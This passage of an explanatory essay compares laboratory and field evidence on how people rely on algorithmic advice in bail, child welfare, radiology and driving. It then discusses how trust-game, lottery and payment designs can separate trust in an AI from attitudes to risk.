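| Judge chose signature bond, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool recommended signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, from about 70% of cases where it was hidden to about 75% where it was available. The 75% figure alone therefore overstates how much the judge relied on the recommendation. The number of signature bonds was the same in both groups (705), because shifts toward and away from signature bonds cancelled out.

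A rough calculation allows a comparison between the court and the online experiment. Seeing the recommendation cut the judge's disagreements with it from 30.1% to 24.5% of cases, or by about a fifth, while the online workers moved their estimates about three fifths of the way to the score. The two measures are not equivalent, because an online worker could move an estimate by ten points, but a judge who became slightly more worried about a defendant might still have made the same decision.

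The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found larger effects for some defendants. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the court had the assessment, compared with 58% when it didn't. These changes did not lead to fewer new crimes or missed court dates.

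### Why the judge may have relied less

The online workers had almost no reason to disagree with the score, because they saw only the five facts that the formula used, plus the defendant's race and gender. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. This gave the judge better grounds for ignoring the recommendation.

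The accuracy results support this explanation. Online, the score alone was more accurate than the people who saw it. In Dane County, following every recommendation would have led to more errors than the judge made in predicting both who would miss court and who would commit a new violent crime. So the online workers relied on the score too little, even though they relied on it much more than the judge.

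The judge also had a different task from the online workers, who predicted what a defendant would do. A judge must weigh the risk a defendant poses against the harm of jailing someone whom no court has convicted. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, had laypeople predict rearrests and found that judges' decisions, unlike these predictions, depended partly on factors unrelated to the likelihood of rearrest. The laypeople spent less than ten seconds on most cases.

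Laypeople's task is closer to a judge's when they make decisions instead of predictions. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, studied 2,140 people who made simulated decisions about bail and government loans for home improvements. The algorithmic risk assessment made their predictions more accurate, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the loan task, people became more cautious at every level of perceived risk and approved 8.3% less aid. This drop would not have shown up if they had only made predictions.

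### Patterns that appear in both settings

Green and Chen argue that experiments with laypeople can still reveal problems before a government adopts a tool, because judges and laypeople share many habits of thought. Recent data from New York City support them on one point. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 court appearances between 2021 and 2023. Judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation when the person had earlier convictions or warrants, even though the assessment already accounted for criminal history. Online workers made the same mistake in the 2019 experiment. They tended to raise their estimates above the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions.

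In both settings, this double counting put Black defendants at a disadvantage because they had longer records on average. When the assessment recommended release without bail in violent felony cases, New York judges released 26% of Black defendants and 43% of white defendants without bail. These figures can't show that the assessment widened the gap, since there was no comparison group of judges deciding without it. The Dane County trial made such a comparison and found no change in its measures of racial fairness.

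New York's judges followed release recommendations in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felonies and 30% of violent felonies. But New York law allows bail in virtually all violent felony cases and restricts it in many other cases, so judges had more freedom to reject the advice when the charge was serious. Even without advice, they would have released many people charged with misdemeanours. The difference in rates therefore doesn't establish that people rely on advice less as the stakes rise.

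Caution alone doesn't explain the disagreements either. Judges can expect more criticism for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for jailing a harmless person, which might explain why New York's judges were stricter than their tool. In Dane County, however, the tool was stricter than the judge, who more often overrode it to release people.

### Reliance can fade

The online workers in the 2019 experiment typically finished in 12 minutes, but courts use a tool for years, and its influence can change in that time. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment, which recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants. According to Green and Chen's summary of the evidence, the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level.

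*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found a similar pattern in Travis County, Texas, which introduced its risk assessment overnight. Use of bonds that required no payment rose 6.5% and pretrial detention fell 8.5%, but neither effect lasted longer than two months. Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia also found that judges responded to risk scores at first but appeared to use them less over time.

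The consequences for defendants were as serious in the third month as in the first, so a change in stakes can't explain this decline. Judges may have lost interest in the tools or returned to old habits. Even with large payments, a short experiment would miss the decline.

### Child welfare workers and wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children are to be removed from their home or reported again. A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study what workers did when the score was wrong.

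Workers counted as relying on the score when their decisions matched what the displayed score recommended. They followed the score less often when it was wrong, even for the highest scores, where a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report. Since the county did not plan the errors, the workers had no reason to suspect a test.

Laypeople in the laboratory have usually done worse than the hotline workers. Jones and colleagues' students, for example, kept accepting wrong answers when they got no feedback. But the hotline workers had independent information, because they heard the caller's account and could consult the family's records. They also had training, a supervisor and months of experience with the tool.

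The workers didn't necessarily recognise that a score was wrong. If a fault makes a dangerous case look safe, a worker who decides mostly from the call will probably still order an investigation. Her decisions will therefore conflict with faulty scores more often than with correct ones, and she will appear to have caught errors even if she hardly looked at the scores. Most of the errors were also small. The study therefore shows the value of independent information more clearly than it shows that responsibility for a child makes people examine advice more closely.

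De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn against treating adherence as trust. A worker may believe the tool's estimate of long-term risk and still dismiss a report because another team has just investigated the family.

### Radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied professionals making judgements without consequences. They had about 180 radiologists assess old chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's estimate moved towards the AI's, and concluded that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it and their own view came partly from the same image.

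Eisemann and colleagues (2025) observed 119 radiologists in Germany's breast-screening programme, where a missed cancer could be fatal. The study covered about 463,000 women, and the radiologists could choose whether to use the AI for each examination. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. When a radiologist judged an image normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again. The radiologists accepted about a quarter of the roughly 4,000 prompts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

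Radiologists in both studies often kept to their own judgement, so the laboratory result does not seem to be due only to the lack of real consequences. The size of the effect is harder to compare because the AI's task, the images and the workload differed. Cancer is also rare in screening, so most of the AI's warnings were probably false alarms, and rejecting three quarters of them may have been reasonable. Neither study shows whether the radiologists trusted the AI less when a patient depended on them.

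### Drivers on real roads

Driving differs from the other examples because the person who relies on the system can be hurt if it fails. Eriksson and colleagues (2017) compared 26 people who traded control with an automated car in a simulator to 12 who did so on public roads. The two groups gave similar ratings for workload and for how useful and satisfying the system was. But the handovers were not urgent, so the road group faced little more danger than in ordinary driving.

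Longer studies show what drivers do once the system is familiar. Reagan and colleagues (2021) recorded 20 volunteers who drove cars with partial automation for four weeks. Such cars can steer and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road. The researchers measured how often drivers showed signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone or taking their hands off the wheel. With one of the two car models, drivers were more than twice as likely to show these signs after a month as at the beginning.

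Real danger did not keep these drivers attentive, which complicates the virtual-ramp study's conclusion that experiments without risk may exaggerate how careless people become with automation. The drivers may have stopped noticing the danger after weeks without an accident, in which case their perceived risk fell while the actual risk stayed the same. Sessions of an hour or less may underestimate carelessness because they give people little time to become so comfortable.

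Judges used their tools less over time, while these drivers depended on theirs more. One likely reason is that drivers constantly see the car staying in its lane and gain some comfort from letting it steer, whereas judges rarely see that a recommendation was right and gain little from following it.

### Who decides and who is at risk

Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, but in court the person who decides whether to follow the advice is usually not the one who will suffer if it is wrong. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing in Dane County for a man with pending charges who had missed a court date. The court official called it a close decision and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." The official's own freedom and salary did not depend on whether the tool was right. If it had been wrong to recommend release, someone else might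 have been hurt, and if it had wrongly recommended cash bail, the man might have stayed in jail.

The judge could still be vulnerable in other ways. He may care about what happens to the people in his court, and if the advice leads to a bad outcome for them, he has lost something that matters to him. He may also face criticism. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven people who build AI systems and seven who were subject to decisions made with AI. One of the builders counted responsibility among the risks that make trust relevant. By this standard, a judge or a doctor is vulnerable even when only someone else can be physically harmed.

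But responsibility can also lead people to follow advice they don't trust. Officials who follow a tool's recommendation can point to it if something goes wrong, but have to defend the decision alone if they override it. Green and Chen cite earlier work that calls this a "moral buffer", a distance that automation puts between people and the effects of their decisions. If officials follow a tool to avoid blame, greater accountability will increase their reliance on it without increasing their trust.

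The defendant is vulnerable, but he doesn't choose whether the court uses the tool. In Luhmann's terms, he faces a danger rather than a risk, because any harm results from someone else's decision. He can have an opinion about the tool, and he might be willing to depend on it if asked. But he can't act on that opinion, so his behaviour isn't evidence of whether he trusts the tool.

The seven decision subjects in the interviews cared about this lack of control. Five had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to a service. They felt excluded from decisions about them, and one wanted to negotiate with the AI and point out what it had missed. One job applicant said that trusting the system went together with trusting the people who used it, and that those people should at least tell applicants about it. The decision subjects had little use for an explanation of how the AI works unless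 it helped them contest the result.

They also feared some harms that researchers don't normally simulate. One person described feeling vulnerable when a dating app's recommendations seemed to imply that he or she was ugly. Vereschak and colleagues conclude that the area in which people use an AI doesn't determine how risky it feels, because people have different priorities. The interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the researchers recruited partly through friends and colleagues. None of the seven had been a defendant or described a medical decision.

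A study of decisions with serious real consequences can still be a weak test of whether trust requires vulnerability. A judge's decision matters far more than an online worker's estimate, but only the worker clearly has a personal stake, even if it is a few cents. To know whether the judge is vulnerable too, researchers would have to ask what the judge expects to lose.

### How much of the difference is due to risk?

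The laboratory and field studies differ in much more than their consequences:

| Decision | Reliance in the laboratory | Reliance in the field | Differences besides the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Online workers moved 61% of the way to the score | Seeing the advice reduced the judge's disagreements by about a fifth | Legal training, extra information, public accountability, a decision instead of a prediction, months of use |
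| Child welfare | Students kept accepting wrong answers to other kinds of questions | Workers followed wrong scores less often than correct ones | Training, access to records, supervision, caseload, approval needed for some overrides |
| Radiology | Radiologists gave the AI too little weight | Radiologists accepted about a quarter of prompts to look again | Type of image, rarity of disease, workload, freedom to choose when to use the AI |
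| Driving | Similar ratings in a simulator and on the road | Less attention after a month with one system | Weeks of use, familiar routes, comfort gained from the system |

The figures allow a rough comparison of size only for the bail decisions, where the judge relied on the advice much less than the online workers did. Risk may be part of the reason, but the judge also had more information, which would reduce reliance even if nothing were at stake. These data are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed. The other comparisons don't suggest that real consequences reliably make people more careful with advice either, since the drivers became less careful.

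Experiments with real judges and imaginary defendants come closer to holding expertise constant. Green and Chen describe one in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a wealthier one. So professionals can respond to a score when nobody's freedom is at stake, but it is unclear whether the same judges would have responded less in a real case. To find out, researchers would need to give the same judges matching real and imaginary cases, with the same information and time for each, and randomly choose which cases included the score.

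Trust is even harder to compare, because the studies of courts and child welfare recorded people's decisions but not how much they trusted the tool. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that Fike and colleagues reviewed, people's trust ratings fell more than their reliance on an AI after it made mistakes. The judges in Texas and Virginia could have become less interested in using the tool without changing their opinion of it.

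## How can an experiment create risk and still measure trust?

A participant who accepts an AI's recommendation unchecked when money is at stake may trust the AI, or she may just enjoy a gamble. Removing the stakes doesn't solve the problem, because she may then accept the recommendation just to finish quickly. Economists had to separate trust from a taste for risk long before anyone studied AI advice, because their usual measure of trust is a game in which people risk money on a stranger.

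### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published the trust game in 1995. In one version, the first player has 100 points and decides how many to send to a second player, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee chooses how much to return. If the first player sends 60, she keeps 40 and the trustee receives 180. She finishes with 130 if he returns 90, and with 40 if he returns nothing. She gains only if he returns more than 60, a third of what he received. The points are worth money, and the players are anonymous and play only once, so the trustee has no financial reason to return anything.

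Researchers treat the amount the first player sends as a measure of trust. The game meets the conditions in Lee and See's definition, since the outcome is uncertain and she can lose money. But of her possible reasons for sending more, only expecting more back is trust in Lee and See's sense. She may also send more because she doesn't mind risk or because she wants the trustee to have the money.

The amount people send also depends on how researchers run the game. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) combined 162 versions with more than 23,000 participants and found that people sent less when chance determined their payment and when they played with a simulated partner. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 games, differences in procedure explained about 40% of the variation in trust. An average of 50 points out of 100 is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison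 group that played under the same rules.

### Do people who take risks send more?

If the amount sent mainly reflected a taste for risk, people who take more risks elsewhere should send more. Eckel and Wilson (2004) tested this in *Is trust a risky decision?* with 232 people at two American universities. Each first player had 10 laboratory dollars, worth $5, and could keep them or lend them to a partner at the other university. The loan doubled to 20, and the partner decided how much to return.

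Participants also completed three measures of risk-taking. The first was a questionnaire about activities such as fast skiing, and the second was Holt and Laury's series of choices between safe and risky lotteries. The third was a choice between a guaranteed 10 laboratory dollars and a card draw that paid between 0 and 20, with odds similar to the returns in earlier trust games.

Of the 116 first players, 82% made the loan, and none of the three measures predicted who did (the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.07). This is only weak evidence that risk attitudes don't matter. A study of 116 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least about 0.26, and so few people refused to lend that there was little variation to explain. The measures also barely agreed with one another. The correlation between the two lottery tasks was −0.08, although both should measure attitudes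 to financial risk. Since neither task predicted choices in the other, they are a poor test of whether lending is a gamble.

First players who expected to get more back were much more likely to lend, as they should be if lending reflects trust. But Eckel and Wilson asked about expectations after the decision and did not pay for accurate answers, so players may have reported expectations that justified what they had just done.

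Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, compared the trust game with a closely matched gamble, using 291 students in Mannheim. In two versions of the game, a person decided how much to return to the investor. In the other two, a computer drew the return at random from the results of Berg and colleagues' experiment, and investors saw a graph of those results. One of the computer versions included a second student who made no decisions but received whatever the computer did not return, so the researchers could check whether generosity affected how much investors sent.

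Among investors who sent anything, Holt and Laury's risk measure predicted how much they sent when the computer decided, but not when a person did. It did not predict, in either case, who sent nothing. The measure works for at least one similar gamble, which Eckel and Wilson could not show. But as with the alarm experiments, finding a link in one group but not the other is weaker evidence than directly testing whether the groups differ. Houser and colleagues allow that risk attitudes may influence trust in some way they did not detect.

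Researchers who study AI often want to add a short risk questionnaire and adjust their results for the answers, but these experiments give little reason to think that this removes the problem.

### Losing to a person and losing to chance

People may also dislike losing money to a person more than losing it to chance. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered each first player a choice between a guaranteed $10 and a risky option that paid either $15 or $8. In one version, chance decided the result and there was no second person. In another, chance still decided, but a passive second person received $15 if the first player got $15, and $22 if the first player got $8. In the trust version, the second person chose between these two results and could earn an extra $7 by letting the first player down.

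Each first player stated the lowest probability of the good result at which she would give up the certain $10. The true probability did not depend on her answer. If it was below her minimum, she received the $10, and otherwise she got the gamble. She therefore had no reason to exaggerate her minimum. A player who cared only about average winnings would have answered 0.29.

| Who decided the result | First players | Average minimum probability | Average winnings at that probability |
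|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, nobody else affected | 25 | 0.37 | $10.59 |
| Chance, second person affected | 29 | 0.32 | $10.24 |
| The second person | 31 | 0.54 | $11.78 |

The winnings in the last column follow from the payoffs. On average, people required about $1.50 more in expected winnings to depend on a person than to accept the same gamble with a passive recipient.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute this to betrayal aversion, an extra dislike of losing because someone chose to let you down. They acknowledge that people may instead dislike giving up control or fear misjudging a stranger, and that their data can't separate these explanations. The groups were small, and everyone in a session played the same version, so differences between sessions could have contributed to the result. Some players may also have confused the odds they required with the odds they thought a decent person would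 offer. The most common answer in the trust version was 0.75.

The pattern extends beyond students in Boston. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that people in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman, generally demanded better odds when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance. But other motives may lead people to trust more. *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) contrasts the fear of betrayal with the idea that people trust strangers on principle. Someone could think the odds are poor and still send money because refusing would seem insulting.

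### What a lottery control removes

The standard control is a lottery with the same odds and payoffs as the trust game. Suppose 70% of trustees return half of what they receive and 30% return nothing. A first player who sends 60 points has a 70% chance of finishing with 130 and a 30% chance of finishing with 40. In the lottery, she can stake 60 points on a random draw with the same two results. If she stakes as much on the draw as on the trustee, her behaviour gives no evidence that she treats him differently from a gamble.

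If she stakes different amounts in the two tasks, the interpretation depends on whether she knew the odds in both. When the researcher tells her about the 70% in both tasks, her expectations should be the same, so the difference reflects how she feels about depending on the trustee. The comparison then excludes her attitude to risk, but it also excludes her expectation, which is what Lee and See call trust. When she learns the odds only for the lottery, the difference also reflects her own estimate of the trustee and any dislike of unknown odds. A researcher who wants to measure her expectation should therefore also ask her for it directly before she decides, and pay her for accuracy.

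Random assignment is a simpler solution to part of the problem. If 600 people use one AI and 600 use another, both groups will contain about the same number of people who like taking risks. Differences in risk attitude will make the results noisier, but they can't explain why one group sends more on average. Researchers need the lottery when they interpret the overall level of trust, rank individuals, or compare groups that they did not assign at random, such as countries or professions.

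### An AI as the trustee

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) used the trust game with an AI trustee. In their second study, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least four minutes, mostly about everyday topics such as food. The researchers randomly varied how human the chatbot seemed. Some people got one that had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally and varied its response speed, while others got a fast, neutral one with a robot emoji. The chatbot was also either warm and sociable or mainly factual. Participants then answered questions about trust and decided how many of 100 points to send to the AI. The points were worth money, and the researchers did not fix the AI's response in advance.

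People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest one on a five-point scale, but they sent both almost the same amount. The amounts differed by 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests showed that any real difference was smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly in the whole sample either, so the questionnaire and the game gave consistent results.

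Reported trust and points sent agreed less within countries. Brazilians reported more trust in a humanlike chatbot, and Japanese participants reported less trust in one of the humanlike versions, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe no matching changes in the points these groups sent. This could mean that what people report differs from what they do, but the evidence is weak. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only differences of 0.4 standard deviations or more. The researchers also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would reach statistical significance by chance.

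It is also unclear what the number of points sent measured. The researchers told participants that nobody knew how the AI made its decision and that it was motivated to maximise its own points. In a single round, the AI would get the most points by returning nothing, so participants who believed the instructions should have sent nothing. Those who sent points may have doubted the instructions, expected the AI to be fair anyway, or wanted to see what would happen. Chatting with the AI about food gave them little evidence of how it would divide points.

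Even with better instructions, the game would test a different kind of trust from the one that matters for advice. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, whether a trustee shares depends on benevolence and integrity, but a loan recommendation is useful if the AI has the ability to predict repayment. A loan officer could sensibly send a chatbot no points and still follow its advice about borrowers. A game in which an AI advises an investor about a human borrower would be closer to a loan officer's job.

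#### Can an AI betray someone?

People can be betrayed only by someone who could have honored their trust and chose not to, so those who regard a chatbot as a device should demand the same odds from it as from a lottery, while those who regard it as an agent may demand better odds. People's own descriptions of a chatbot don't settle which view they hold. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of 1,100 people rated the chatbot as conscious when a scale offered that option, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not.

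Results from the older games are no clearer. Johnson and Mislin found that people sent less to simulated partners, but Eckel and Wilson found that first players who doubted their partner was real were more likely to lend. Eckel and Wilson think these players were deciding whether to trust the experimenters. Similarly, a participant who sends points to a chatbot may be relying on the researchers, or on the company that trained it, to have made it fair.

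Bohnet and Zeckhauser's method could test whether people treat relying on an AI as anything more than a gamble. Researchers would randomly assign participants to depend on a person, an AI or a random draw, with the same payoffs, and ask for the lowest odds of a good outcome they would accept. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe no random-draw condition, so their results can't show whether participants saw the chatbot as more than a gamble.

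### Choosing what participants can lose

Experiments on AI advice usually put money, time or something imaginary at stake. In a task with 20 questions, paying 25 cents for each correct answer is financially the same as giving participants $5 and deducting 25 cents for each mistake. But deductions take away money that participants already consider theirs, so they fit the idea of vulnerability more closely. Vereschak and colleagues warn that overly large bonuses may put participants under unnecessary pressure.

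Time penalties have an advantage over money because the penalty for a mistake is in the same unit as the time spent checking. A researcher who pays a bonus has to guess how much participants value the seconds they spend checking. But if a mistake leads to a 20-second wait and a check takes five seconds, anyone who gives the AI less than a 75% chance of being right can expect to save time by checking, whatever their hourly wage. This fails if participants look at their phones during the wait, or if checking is tiring as well as slow.

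Virtual losses are the easiest kind to arrange, but their effects are the hardest to interpret because nobody knows how long a participant would spend checking to avoid a simulated crash. In their guidelines, Vereschak and colleagues recommend that researchers create vulnerability through the outcome of the task. If the outcome is virtual, they recommend also assessing how immersed participants are and how likely they are to behave realistically. They cite research in experimental economics suggesting that people make more realistic risky decisions when a virtual environment is immersive enough, but they leave open whether virtual losses can replace real ones.

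Vereschak and colleagues also recommend the term "trust-related behavioral measures" for data such as how often people follow advice. The term makes clear that behaviour is not the attitude itself. They recommend established questionnaires for measuring the attitude, specifically ones that cover vulnerability and positive expectations equally. Of the 21 questionnaires in their review, eight focused mainly on expectations and eight mainly on vulnerability. Two experiments with the same bonus could reach different conclusions about trust because their questionnaires measured different parts of it.

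### Checking that participants felt the risk

A bonus creates perceived risk only if participants notice and care about it, so researchers need a manipulation check. A single question such as "How risky did this feel?" is ambiguous because a participant may be thinking of the money or the AI's faults. Stuck and Tomlinson distinguish perceived situational risk from perceived relational risk, and Stuck developed and validated a scale for each in her doctoral thesis.

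If situational risk concerns the circumstances and relational risk concerns the partner, raising the stakes should increase the first and leave the second unchanged. If participants offered a larger bonus rate both risks higher, they may have examined the advice more closely and come to doubt the AI, so the researcher can't attribute their extra checking to the money alone. If neither rating changes, the larger bonus didn't make participants feel more at risk, so the researcher can't conclude from unchanged reliance that risk has no effect.

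Stuck and Tomlinson's model has a third element, a person's general tendency to take risks. This tendency is worth measuring to describe the sample, even though it predicted little in the trust games.

The timing of the check matters too, because people who have just lost money may remember the task as riskier than it felt at the time. Researchers can avoid this by asking after the practice round and before the first paid decision. Asking then may draw attention to the risk, so it makes sense to question a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare the two halves' behavior.

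### A bonus that separates levels of trust

An experimenter can use the earlier calculation about verification to set a bonus so that only some participants should check the AI. Suppose participants assess 20 old loans with an AI's help. For five cents, a participant can have her answer corrected if it is wrong. She doesn't learn whether the AI was right until the end, so buying checks doesn't change her opinion of it during the task.

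Suppose a right answer earns 25 cents, a wrong one earns nothing, and checking the AI's answer costs 5 cents. Checking is worthwhile for a participant who thinks the AI has less than an 80% chance of being right. At 70%, she expects to lose 7.5 cents on average by not checking, which is more than the fee. At 90%, she expects to lose only 2.5 cents, so she should not check. A pilot would show whether participants' estimates fall on both sides of 80%.

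Several bonuses give a finer measurement. The researcher can use each of four bonuses for five loans, in random order:

| Bonus for a right answer | Gives the AI a 70% chance | Gives it 85% | Gives it 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 25 cents | Check | Accept | Accept |
| 50 cents | Check | Check | Accept |
| $1 | Check | Check | Check |

A participant who starts paying for checks when the bonus is 50 cents probably thinks the AI has an 80% to 90% chance of being right. Each bonus applies to several loans because her choices won't be perfectly consistent, particularly if some applications look odder than others. Each participant can earn at most $9.25 in bonuses, so 200 participants would cost at most $1,850. Paying for only one randomly chosen loan would be cheaper, but random payment reduced the amounts people sent in the trust game, and it could affect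 checking too.

The participant's attitude to risk still affects these choices, but a lottery can correct for this. The researcher offers her a card draw worth 25 cents, tells her that she can pay five cents to guarantee the prize, and asks for the lowest chance of winning at which she would not pay. Someone neutral towards risk would answer 80%. If she answers 88% and later accepts the AI's advice unchecked with 25 cents at stake, she presumably believes the AI has at least an 88% chance of being right.

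If she pays for the check instead, the result is less clear, because she may think the AI is less reliable than that, or she may mind an AI's mistake more than an unlucky card. Asking her how often she expects the AI to be right would help separate these explanations.

### Ethical limits

Some researchers create risk with threats they don't intend to carry out. For example, in the flight-simulator experiment at Old Dominion University, the threat was having to repeat the session, but nobody had to. An empty threat takes few resources and spares participants the harm, but it misleads them about what they agreed to. It can also spoil later experiments, because people who learn that one threat was false have reason to doubt the next. Carrying out the threat would be honest, but the worst performers would have to spend another hour in the experiment.

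Participants may doubt even truthful instructions. Eckel and Wilson used no deception, but between 29% and 58% of first players doubted that their partner was a real person, depending on how much they knew about the partner. Researchers therefore have to show participants that the risk is real. In the lottery versions of their experiment, Bohnet and Zeckhauser wrote the true probability on a piece of paper before anyone made a decision, sealed it in an envelope and taped the envelope to the blackboard.

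An experiment can deduct real money and still pay fairly if participants can lose only a bonus paid on top of their wage. At $12 an hour, a 20-minute session earns $4. The researcher can guarantee the $4, add a $5 bonus and deduct money for mistakes only from the bonus. Someone who gets everything wrong still earns a normal wage. However, participants may regard the bonus as a gift and take more risks with it than they would with their savings, so the experiment can't show what they would do with money they need.

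Researchers can also put a small part of someone else's pay at risk. In one version of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment and one version of Houser and colleagues', a passive participant's payment depended on another person's choice and on chance. A study of judges or doctors could do the same, so that accepting wrong advice reduces the pay of another participant, who has agreed to this and keeps a guaranteed minimum. The decision-maker would be responsible for someone else, but would not face the publicity or professional blame that a judge can face.

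### What each design can show

The conclusions a researcher can draw depend on what participants could lose, whether they could check, and what the comparison group did. Researchers can claim that a feature of the AI caused a difference only if they assigned participants to groups at random. Random assignment is assumed for every group comparison in the table.

| Design | What the researcher can claim | What remains open |
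|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, flat pay | How people rate the AI, and which version they rate higher | Whether they would depend on it with something to lose |
| Reliance, flat pay | How often people follow advice when mistakes cost them nothing | Whether they trust the AI or want to save effort |
| Virtual loss with a manipulation check | How people act in a situation that they say felt risky | Whether they would act the same way with a real loss |
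| Bonus or deduction, no way to check | Whether people act as if the AI is more accurate than they are | How accurate they think the AI is |
| Bonus with a paid check, one amount | Whether people act as if the AI's accuracy is above or below one threshold | How far their attitude to risk shifts that threshold |
| Several bonuses, a paid check and a lottery | Roughly how likely people think the AI is to be right | Whether they trust its intentions |
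| Trust game with an AI trustee | Whether a feature of the AI changes how much money people hand over | Why they hand it over, and whether they would follow its advice |
| Trust game and a lottery with the same stated odds | Whether people treat the AI differently from chance | Whether the reason is betrayal aversion, generosity or loss of control |
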